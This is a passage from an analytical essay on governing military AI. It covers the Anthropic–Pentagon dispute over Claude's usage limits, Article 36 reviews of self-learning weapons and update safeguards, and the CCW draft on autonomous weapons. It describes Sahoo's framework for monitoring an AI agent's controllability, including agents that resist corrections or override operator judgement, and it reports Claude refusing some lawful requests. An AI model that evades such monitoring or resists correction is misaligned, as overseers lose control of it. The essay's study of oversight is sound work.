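Authority may also move to a new organisation. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners want the command to begin work by October 2027. They intend to consult Congress about its powers, but wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities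 as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate.

A Senate bill would create a similar command by statute. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The organisation that most wants the weapons to pass would then be testing them. Commanders know best what a realistic test looks like, so they should help design it, but someone outside the command should decide whether the weapon passed.

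ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes Hegseth's order of 28 September, which makes it harder to refuse requests for systems that defend against drones. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The order doesn't change the rules for operating these systems, and delay in getting them can kill soldiers. But if officials must justify a refusal in writing and need not justify an approval as fully, they will tend to approve.

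### Britain and France

Britain's Ministry of Defence also sets the human role by policy rather than by statute. In 2022 it said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean a person supervises the weapon in real time or sets its limits beforehand. A 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers across the defence organisation responsible for ensuring that AI projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Like the American approach, however, the British one doesn't guarantee that an operator can stop any particular attack.

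This position may be changing. The Russian news item *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (72news.ru) mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets, but gives no details.

The French government has refused to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021, the defence ministry's ethics committee advised the government to renounce lethal weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by the military command. The committee would accept lethal weapons with some autonomy if commanders set the limits of each mission and remained responsible.

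A weapon that rewrote its own rules for choosing targets during a mission would cross that line. A frozen weapon that chose targets within limits set by an officer might be acceptable, even if nobody approved each attack. So France rules out a narrow class of weapons, but the three countries are much closer on who decides the rest. Ministries set the human role, commanders choose how to use the weapon within it, and an operator can stop an attack only if the ministry and the commander have both left her a way to do so.

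### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

None of these policies gives the company that supplies the software any decision to make. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to keep some control over how the Pentagon used its general-purpose AI model, Claude. Claude is very different from a system trained to fly a fighter jet, but a company that trained such a system could seek similar control.

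While negotiating a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports, and said that private companies should not constrain military action. In February Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage. Anthropic sued in March.

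The Justice Department told the court that the restrictions left the military uncertain about how it could use Claude and might disable systems during an operation. It said the designation was a response to Anthropic's rejection of contract terms, not to the company's views on AI safety. Anthropic called the designation retaliation for those views and said it had no chance to contest it.

Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic twice. In March she temporarily blocked the designation and wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). The military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. In August she ruled the designation "illegal and baseless", according to a Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

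On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from performing national-security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that Anthropic's actions mattered rather than its motives.

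The two courts applied different laws. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, explains that the law in the California case focuses on hostile or malicious conduct, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling on the other law. But the two courts interpreted the government's conduct differently. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished a critic, while the majority in Washington found that it had responded to a refusal of contract terms.

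The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though other parts of the government may still buy it. In late October, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On these accounts, both courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that says AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but neither decided whether the supplier is right.

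### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The case for leaving the decision to an elected government is strong. Voters can remove a government, and the state is responsible under international law for what its forces do. Ministers also see intelligence that a company doesn't. And if suppliers can impose their ethics on an army, a supplier with poor ethics might press for fewer human checks than the government wants.

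This argument is weaker when the government decides in secret, because officials who claim authority from voters should tell those voters what they have decided. The American rule is an internal directive, the new targeting doctrine is unpublished, and Congress has never voted on which attacks need a person's approval.

Anthropic's side of the argument rests on its engineers' knowledge of how Claude fails, often in ways that a buyer wouldn't think to test. If the company believes Claude can't safely select targets but sells it for that purpose anyway, it shares the blame for the deaths. A maker's refusal is therefore useful evidence, and a ministry that overrules it should have test results that address the maker's concerns. But the refusal isn't proof, because Anthropic doesn't know every sensor, limit and safeguard that the Pentagon might build around Claude, and it has its reputation to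 consider as well as safety.

A supplier's influence over military decisions depends largely on how it enforces its limits on use. If a limit is only a contract clause, the software can still do what the clause forbids, so the government can break the clause and argue about it in court. A refusal trained into the model is more serious, because it could stop a lawful task halfway through, and the commander may not know in advance which tasks it will affect. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. A company that could switch off the model remotely could veto individual attacks without having an officer's information or legal duties.

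Trump's June memorandum mainly targets this last kind of power. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, and a company that openly declines one use before signing has not disabled anything. But an agency could easily apply the order as the firm reads it.

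The fairest arrangement lets a supplier refuse a use before the sale and the government buy from another supplier. Once soldiers rely on a system, the supplier shouldn't be able to change or stop it without the government's knowledge. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault should have to report it and be free to withdraw its assurance that the system is fit for that use. The government would then have to decide openly whether to keep using the system, with the warning on file. A company still couldn't prevent the weapon from existing, since a less cautious competitor might build it.

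### Keeping control over a supplied model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, take the government's side of this problem and propose a technical solution. They define "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models and reviewers, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who approves the final action. The state can lack this control even with a person in the loop if the supplier has already determined which options that person sees.

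The paper lists five ways in which a supplier can gain influence without meaning any harm. It can build its own policy into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or hide how it works from the user. It can also gain influence more slowly, as staff get used to what the model will and won't do and start to treat the model's limits as their own.

The proposed solution is to surround the supplier's model with software that the state owns. The model analyses data and suggests options. The state's software chooses which model to use, applies the rules, keeps the records and sends serious decisions to a person. If one supplier leaves, the state switches to another model and carries on.

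This would help with updates and records, where the state can insist on a fixed version and its own log. It would help less with a model trained to refuse, because the surrounding software can block an action but can't make the model perform one. The state would have to replace the model, which is a large change in a weapon. The old model's test results would be weak evidence about the new one, and under Directive 3000.09 a substantially different algorithm can require a new senior review. An army that wanted a spare model ready for war would have to test both in advance.

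Wei and Shu also require that a model's output never directly trigger an attack. Their design preserves the state's authority by requiring a person's approval, so it would rule out the fully autonomous weapons at the centre of the dispute. A government that wanted such weapons would need another way to keep control of them. The paper reports no experiment and promotes a design whose inner workings Wei and Shu keep secret, so it is more useful as a list of questions to address in a contract than as evidence that the design works.

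### Putting the rule into law

Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants a clearer rule but doesn't ask Congress to write it. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop, because the answer depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. The terms also set no standard for how well the person must understand the decision, and they leave out the people who made earlier choices.

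He wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets, with different forms of control at different stages. He thinks the department already applies such a standard in a disjointed way. His criticism of the loop is convincing, but "meaningful" could be interpreted as loosely as "appropriate" unless the policy specifies what control requires for each kind of weapon. The next secretary could also change even a better policy.

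A rule that kept humans involved in nuclear decisions seems to have disappeared without a vote. DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", and the memorandum's replacement doesn't repeat the prohibition. Other rules may well still keep a person in the decision.

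Congress could prevent this by law. So far it has mostly required reports from the Pentagon, and the Senate's provision for a new command sets no rule on overrides. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for a human decision would be easy to check, but it may not prevent mistakes, since the crew that shot down the British Tornado had far longer than that.

Legislators are better placed to settle who may decide, and what those people must record, than to set one human role for every weapon. A single rule would be too strict for a ship under missile attack or too lax for a drone targeting people, and manufacturers would design weapons to fall just outside its definitions. Legislators could, for example, forbid any weapon from attacking people without a person's approval unless named officials had signed an exception, limit each exception to a year, and require an unclassified count of exceptions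 and waivers. The Pentagon could still adjust technical standards as the machines improved, but it couldn't remove the human role by rewriting a directive.

The best objection is that a war may require a decision before legislators can act. But a statute could allow the Deputy Secretary to act at once in an emergency, as the directive does now, as long as the exception expired after a short time unless Congress extended it.

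### Who should be able to remove an override

Civilian officials who answer to the legislature should decide whether to remove a weapon's human veto, with advice from testers who report to neither the command that uses the weapon nor its supplier. The command shouldn't remove the veto on its own authority, even if it reports that the machine is now better than its operators, because it benefits directly from a faster weapon and may have run the tests. The supplier shouldn't decide either, because it may want to remove the veto to sell a more autonomous product, or keep it to avoid blame.

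Whoever decides whether to keep the override needs evidence about both the machine and the override. The simplest way to get it is to keep the override for a trial period and record every case. Suppose the weapon proposes 1,000 attacks and the operators stop 60. Reviewers who don't know which attacks were stopped then examine the cases, using all the intelligence that has since come in. They find that eight of the 60 would have been wrongful and 52 would have been right. Dividing 52 by eight gives 6.5, so on accuracy alone the override is worth keeping if a wrongful attack is more than 6.5 times as bad as a missed right one.

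Eight is a small number, though, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16, if the cases are independent. An official who thinks a wrongful attack is 10 times as bad as a missed one therefore can't yet tell whether the veto does more good than harm, and should keep it until the record is longer. The reviewers also have to examine attacks that went ahead, because those include the mistakes that operators didn't catch. If most of the mistakes got through, the officials should first find out whether better pictures or more time would help the operators catch them.

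The file should list the software version, the places and target types in the trial, and any warning from the supplier. It should also separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. The officials should then sign a statement of which attacks may go ahead without a veto, where, and until what date. A trial over open sea wouldn't justify removing the veto near a town, and a new software version would need a new decision.

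Restoring the override should be much easier than removing it. A commander who sees the weapon attack something strange should be able to immediately require approval for every attack, without a signed explanation or permission from Washington. Only the officials who removed the override, or their successors, should be able to remove it again.

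## Approving and monitoring a weapon that keeps learning

An approval to field a weapon, or to remove its operator's veto, covers only the software that testers examined. If that software later changes, the approval does not cover the new version. International law already requires most states to check new weapons before using them, but the check suits equipment that does not change, such as rifles and shells.

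### The review that Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty to review begins when a state first studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that an early review can be light, while a review during development usually has to be more thorough.

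A state can assign the review to a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Reviewers must know all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law, and understand the weapon well enough to interpret the test results. Buchan thinks a commander in the field may lack both kinds of knowledge when the weapon uses AI. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's or another government's.

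More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. The United States and Israel are not parties but review new weapons. Governments tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't judge how thorough they are.

Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected use and can approve the weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it is accurate.

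In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes the traditional steps of a legal review. Reviewers establish that the item needs a review, check whether it is specifically banned, test it against general rules such as the one on unnecessary suffering, and apply any national policy. They don't normally ask whether each attack would be lawful. Sanders and Copeland point out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that the reviewer presumes a human operator will obey the law.

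An autonomous weapon takes over part of the operator's job, so Copeland proposes an additional "functional review" of whether the software can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Testers would run the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. Australia added this review to its official guide and in 2024 planned to trial it over the following one to two years.

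### Why learning undermines the review

A review of a rifle's design remains valid because the rifle works the same way on the battlefield as it did on the test range. Hua gives two reasons why this isn't true of a weapon that keeps learning. People can't easily predict how it will handle a new input, so old test results become unreliable. They also can't easily explain its decisions afterwards, so a reviewer can't find out what has changed by reading the software.

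In *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, McFarland and Assaad write that if a weapon were reviewed only once, before fielding, the reviewers would need to anticipate everything that might cause it to change its behaviour, work out each change, and be confident that all the results would be lawful. They think this may be impossible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Even if each encounter could shift the weapon's policy in only two ways, there could be more than a million possible policies after 20 encounters (2²⁰).

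Hua favours a legal test proposed by Alan Schuller, under which a learning weapon is acceptable if its compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. If the weapon passes, the law requires no further human control while it operates. Hua would also require designers to make compliance as likely as they can. This standard is sensible, but it leaves open how a reviewer could become confident about a policy the weapon hasn't learned yet.

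Buchan argues that a weapon counts as new, and so requires another review, if it has changed materially. Software that defends a state's own network needs a new review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's, but a drone doesn't need one just because engineers have made it lighter to save fuel. With a neural network, the size of a software change is a poor guide to whether it is material, because a small adjustment can reverse a decision that was already close. Someone has to test the weapon's behaviour to find out.

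### Four ways to handle learning in use

The strictest option is to forbid any change to a weapon's policy after fielding. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon learning in real time almost certainly couldn't pass the necessary tests, which supports at least a ban on learning during missions. But a complete ban would prevent the weapon from adapting when the enemy changes tactics. In a scenario that two US Army officers discuss in a Lieber Institute article, the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. Under a complete ban, the weapon would continue to fail to recognise those tanks until a new model arrived. The ban also wouldn't prevent errors caused by changes in the weapon's surroundings. A frozen system that mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket launchers could perform well all winter and then start killing farmers in spring.

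A less restrictive rule lets engineers retrain the weapon between missions but requires them to freeze each version and submit it for review. This takes time, and the officers say armies may need some updates within hours. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal approval becomes invalid and one central office must review the weapon again, a process the officers call a "single point of failure".

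Even if the office reviews every version, it can miss rare faults and gradual deterioration. Suppose the rules let each update raise the rate of wrongful attacks by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. Ten updates could then take the rate from 1% to 3% without breaking the rules. Testers should also compare each new version with the one that officials first approved.

Reviewers could instead approve limits in advance and let the weapon learn within them. McFarland and Assaad would allow it to learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, because this serves the same goal more efficiently. But it must not learn to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or creates a new kind of risk, would need another review.

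This allows adaptation within seconds, but only to problems that the reviewers anticipated. Adapting to the tyres would probably require a new review, because the weapon would have to change what it recognises as a target. Nobody checks the weapon's behaviour inside the limits, and some limits depend on what it has learned. A rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian doesn't protect a civilian whom the weapon has learned to classify as a soldier. Limits on area, time and number of shots are more reliable, because separate software can enforce them without recognising anybody.

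The most permissive approach lets the weapon keep learning while people review it continuously. Sanders and Copeland expect learning weapons to need ongoing legal review. McFarland and Assaad describe growing support for a version of this approach called runtime verification, in which engineers approve a weapon for a limited set of uses, monitor it in service and report changes to regulators. Continuous review restricts adaptation the least, but a reviewer may discover a dangerous change only after the weapon has killed someone unlawfully. The work could also overwhelm reviewers. If 200 drones learn separately, reviewers have 200 versions to check, some of them in places they can't reach during combat.

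McFarland and Assaad conclude that periodic reviews satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. Continuous review therefore also needs limits on learning, since otherwise nobody could say what the weapon might learn between reviews. Buchan denies that the law requires continuous review, because only a material change makes a weapon new. The disagreement may be small in practice, because his view would also require daily reviews of a weapon that changed materially every day.

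Freezing and reviewing each version is the best rule for software that selects targets. Limits set in advance are reasonable for functions such as steering and aiming, as long as those functions can't affect which targets the weapon chooses. But with freezing, engineers could add a useful discovery only to the next version, and people might die while that version awaited approval. If an improvement would prevent one wrongful death a day, a week's review would mean seven more wrongful deaths. That is a good reason to pay for enough testers and lawyers to work quickly, but the review is still necessary, because nobody knows before the tests whether the change is an improvement.

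### How an update can damage behaviour that worked

An engineer could correct one number in the warehouse cart's table without changing the rest. A neural network uses many of the same values in every situation, so retraining it to fix one mistake can cause another.

Suppose a very simple targeting program takes two readings from each vehicle, both between 0 and 1. One measures how much its outline resembles a tank's, and the other measures how much rubber is visible. The program calculates

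score = outline + *w* × rubber

and attacks if the score is at least 0.5. Training sets the value of *w*. The table shows three possible values, with invented readings.

| Vehicle | Outline | Rubber | Old version (*w* = −0.5) | Retrained on tanks only (*w* = 0.3) | Retrained on old and new cases (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare tank | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90, attacks | 0.90, attacks | 0.90, attacks |
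| Tank covered in tyres | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.30, misses it | 0.94, attacks | 0.78, attacks |
| Lorry taking tyres to a garage | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.15, spares it | 0.57, attacks | 0.39, spares it |

The old version misses the disguised tank but correctly spares the lorry. Retraining it only on disguised tanks fixes that error but makes it attack the lorry, which is much worse. A tester who checked only tanks would report complete success. If the engineers include the lorry in the training data, they can find a value that classifies all three vehicles correctly.

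Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*. Training on old cases along with new ones reduces the risk, but it protects only the behaviour those cases cover.

The risk also accumulates. Suppose each unreviewed update has a 1% chance of damaging something important, and the updates are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 updates does damage is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A weapon updated weekly would reach that level within a year. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the damaging updates, the chance would fall to about 5%. The rate for any real weapon could be much higher or lower than 1%, and reviewers who miss one kind of fault may miss it every time.

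### One update, from the battlefield to release

The tyre update could go through eight steps, each with somebody who can stop it.

1. Crews send in recordings of the tanks that their weapons missed. An intelligence officer uses other sources to confirm what each vehicle was, because an enemy who expects an update might disguise civilian lorries to corrupt the data. She can reject any recording she can't confirm.

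2. Engineers retrain a copy of the software on old and new cases together, while the approved version stays in service. The chief engineer can abandon the update if the retrained copy is unstable or if a simpler change would solve the problem.

3. Testers who work for neither the supplier nor the command that wants the update repeat all the old tests. The head of testing can stop the release, and should do so if the new version makes more attacks on protected people, even if its average score has improved.

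4. Another team tests the new behaviour on disguised tanks, tyre lorries, garages and barricades, and its leader can also stop the release. The team needs plenty of cases. If the update makes the weapon attack 5% of tyre lorries, a test with 20 lorries has a 36% chance of missing the fault, while a test with 100 has a chance of less than 1%.

5. A lawyer checks whether the update changes what the weapon can attack, where it can operate, or how much risk it poses to civilians. If so, it needs a new legal review, and the lawyer can block its release until that is complete.

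6. An official with authority over the weapon signs an approval for this version, with an expiry date and a list of places where units may use it. She can refuse or narrow the approval. In the United States, a substantially different algorithm may also need senior review.

7. Operators practise with the new version and learn its known faults. The unit's commander can keep the old version in service until they are ready.

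8. The unit installs the update on a few weapons first and keeps a copy of the old version. Any operator can order a return to the old version, which officials have already approved and whose weakness against disguised tanks is well known.

An army could do much of this within hours if it prepared most of the tests in advance and ran them in simulation, though flight tests would take longer. The two officers writing for the Lieber Institute suggest that a central office could review the basic weapon while lawyers in the theatre of operations review later changes. That would save time. But a lawyer on the commander's own staff may find it hard to refuse an update the commander wants that day, so a lawyer who reports to someone else would be a better check.

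They also suggest a fast-track board that uses AI to screen and prioritise reviews. AI seems fine for choosing which review comes first, but using it to exempt updates from review would be riskier, because a dangerous change misclassified as minor would reach the weapon without a lawyer seeing it.

### Measuring control during a mission

A weapon approved before release may no longer be under human control an hour into a mission. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring that control continuously. The proposal is for AI agents that use large language models to interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and operate software tools. A policy trained only to fly or shoot works differently, but some of the six losses of control that Sahoo lists could affect it too.

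| Loss of control | What Sahoo would measure |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an order | How closely its interpretation matches the intended meaning |
| It accepts a correction but barely changes course | The actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| It relies on its own evidence over the operator's judgement | The largest gap between its confidence and the operator's on any monitored question |
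| Many small actions add up to something irreversible | How much of a fixed budget for irreversible actions is left |
| The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | The time since the last confirmed status report |
| One faulty agent sets off defensive reactions in others | The share of the group that still responds and behaves consistently |

The software would convert each measurement to a score, normally between 0 and 1, and take the lowest as the overall "Control Quality Score". Using the lowest score avoids the main weakness of Nayak and colleagues' weighted total. The software would also occasionally send the agents small, harmless orders to check that they still obeyed.

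An agent would lose authority as the score fell. Above 0.8 it would operate normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 people would check it more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it could take only actions it can reverse. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it could only protect itself, and a person would have to authorise each action. Below 0.2 it would do nothing on its own except follow a safe routine that people had set beforehand. Software outside the agent would enforce these restrictions, so the agent couldn't plan a way to bypass them. Sahoo divides responsibility for the arrangement among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies.

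Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical mission and does not report testing the framework in a trial. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when the enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone makes only 40% of the intended change. The overall score falls to 0.58, which restricts all the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the faulty drone's assessments, and the group returns to normal 22 minutes after the false data appeared.

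This example converts correction results to scores inconsistently. At the start, a result of 0.92 counts as a score of 0.92, but later a result of 0.40 counts as 0.67. On the first scale, the overall score would have been 0.40, on the boundary of the next level of restriction, rather than 0.58. In a real mission, the choice of scale could determine whether a drone was allowed to act.

It is also debatable whether disagreement with the operator should count as a loss of control. On the USS Vincennes, the computer correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to what the crew believed. A falling score would have been a useful alarm, and Sahoo wants agents to show the operator their evidence when they disagree. But resetting the computer's assessment would have erased the correct one.

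Applied to a weapon, the framework would usually stop it from firing when human control weakened, because a strike can't be reversed. An enemy could therefore disarm the weapon by jamming its status reports, just as jamming can disarm any weapon that needs human approval to fire.

### Logs, withdrawal and investigation

For every attack, the log should contain the software version, the sensor data, the software's assessment of the target, the limits in force, the state of the communications link, and what the operator saw and did. If the weapon learns during the mission, the log should also contain a copy of its policy at the moment of the attack. Otherwise investigators can examine only a later version, which might have made a different decision.

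A munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit its record of the attack first, and jamming may prevent that. Because jamming can also cut off human supervision, the least supervised attacks may leave the least evidence. An army could require commanders to suspend use of a type of munition after a set number of its attacks return no record.

Counting mistakes is a slow way to detect a bad update. Suppose the old version attacked wrongfully in 1% of encounters, and the army withdraws any new version that makes four or more wrongful attacks in its first 100 encounters. If the encounters are independent, a version as good as the old one has about a 2% chance of being withdrawn by mistake. But a version that attacks wrongfully twice as often has an 86% chance of staying in service, and one that does so five times as often still has a 26% chance. The army will probably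 also fail to learn of some wrongful attacks. Field monitoring can expose a disastrous update fairly quickly, but testers have to find most smaller faults before release.

Other signs may appear sooner. Operators may veto more attacks, the weapon may encounter more objects unlike those in its training data, or attacks per hour may jump. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, so they should lead to an inspection rather than automatic withdrawal.

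Some events are serious enough that commanders should suspend the version immediately, without waiting for statistics. These include an attack outside the permitted area, an attack on someone who is surrendering, a failure to obey a recall order, and the discovery of software that doesn't match the approved version. Engineers can check for a mismatch with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the software and changes if any part of it does.

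The suspension should cover every weapon running that version, because they probably share the fault. Commanders also need a replacement ready, because a ban on firing can leave troops exposed, as the Patriot order did in 2003. Returning to the previous version, or requiring approval for each attack, may be safer than switching the weapons off.

Investigators can then run the same version on the recorded data and see whether it makes the same decision. If it does, they can change one detail at a time, such as replacing a pipe with a rifle, to find out what triggered the attack. Running earlier versions on the same recording will show which update introduced the fault. Investigators can then ask who approved that update, what the tests had shown, and whether the operator had trained on it. They should not report to the command that used the weapon or to its supplier.

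Sahoo would require an investigation whenever the control score fell below 0.6, even if nobody was hurt. The Patriot's history suggests that investigating near misses is a good idea, whatever one thinks of the score.

### Conditions to settle before buying

An army can do these things only if its supplier gives it the necessary access. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments should settle such requirements when they buy a system rather than try to add them later. They recommend that governments build their legal duties and AI principles into the purchasing process, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks. The expectations should include acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures.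 SIPRI presented the report at the Geneva talks in March 2026. According to the event description published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, procurement is the phase when states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

Traditional military purchasing assumes a finished product that testers can accept or reject, but some suppliers now sell AI as a service, with continuous updates. Goussac and Boulanin report that two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, told a British parliamentary inquiry that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. Britain's new procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and favours fielding a basic version quickly and improving it in service. It contains no explicit guidance on how the defence ministry's commitments on responsible AI apply to this process.

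Ukraine has gone further by letting military units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly on its Brave1 online market. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public. The American Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin find that public documents don't resolve the tension between such speed and a thorough review. Speed has military value because an enemy can develop countermeasures to a new AI system within months. It also makes contract terms more important, because there may be no time to negotiate access after something has gone wrong.

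American guidance from 2022 called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when a system can't meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, adds auditability, communication about incidents and secure decommissioning, and warns that countries that import AI can become dependent on their suppliers.

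For a weapon that receives updates, the contract should also let the government refuse a new version and keep the old one running. It should require the supplier to hand over test results and a description of the training data with each version, report any faults it finds later, and give independent testers enough access to repeat its tests. The government should own the logs and hold a copy of every version it has used. Without these terms, a government may be unable to review the next update properly, and under Article 36 it can't rely on the supplier's review.

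## International rules on human control and learning weapons

Article 36 belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), which applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. A commander who launches a self-learning drone has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as one who orders an artillery barrage. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. No international rule expressly requires that a person be able to stop an autonomous weapon, or limits how much its software may change itself.

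Governments have been trying to agree on rules on human control and learning weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add protocols for particular weapons, which so far include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. These include that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully, and that people remain responsible because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principles didn't settle how much control people must have. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that let governments opposed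 to a treaty take part. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it until the group adopted a final report in September 2026.

### The December 2025 draft

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) deals directly with learning. The group treated the whole text as provisional until it had agreed on everything.

The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon meets this definition even if a person sets the target parameters beforehand or it only destroys objects. The definition doesn't mention AI or learning, so a ship's gun that follows preprogrammed rules and a drone trained by reinforcement learning are subject to the same provisions.

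The group refined this definition in its last week of talks. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the final day, which is not an official record, the Chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft. A drone with both an approval mode and an autonomous mode would apparently count too, even if its owner promised to use only the first. The Chair also distinguished weapons that attack a particular formation picked out by personnel from weapons that choose their own targets within a class. Only the second kind counts as autonomous, which is close to the line the Pentagon draws.

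The draft's most important provision for learning weapons bans the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Suppose a commander wants to use the frozen system that confuses irrigation pipes with rocket launchers. She can anticipate that mistake from the tests, but she also has to limit it, for instance by keeping the system away from farmland. If the weapon learns during the mission, the test results apply to an earlier policy. She can still limit the area, the time and the number of attacks, and over open sea that may be enough. In a town, limiting the weapon to four attacks would cap the wrongful attacks at four, but she still could not anticipate whom it might kill.

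The draft also states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the weapon's use and effects lawful. States should ensure this by requiring a person in a responsible chain of command to assess the legal obligations, and requiring those responsible to limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. States should also restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

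None of this requires a person to approve each attack, and the draft doesn't guarantee an override. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. So a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link could comply, although nobody could recall it. The draft doesn't define "timely", so an operator might have a working off switch but too little time to decide whether to use it.

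### What may a weapon change about its own mission?

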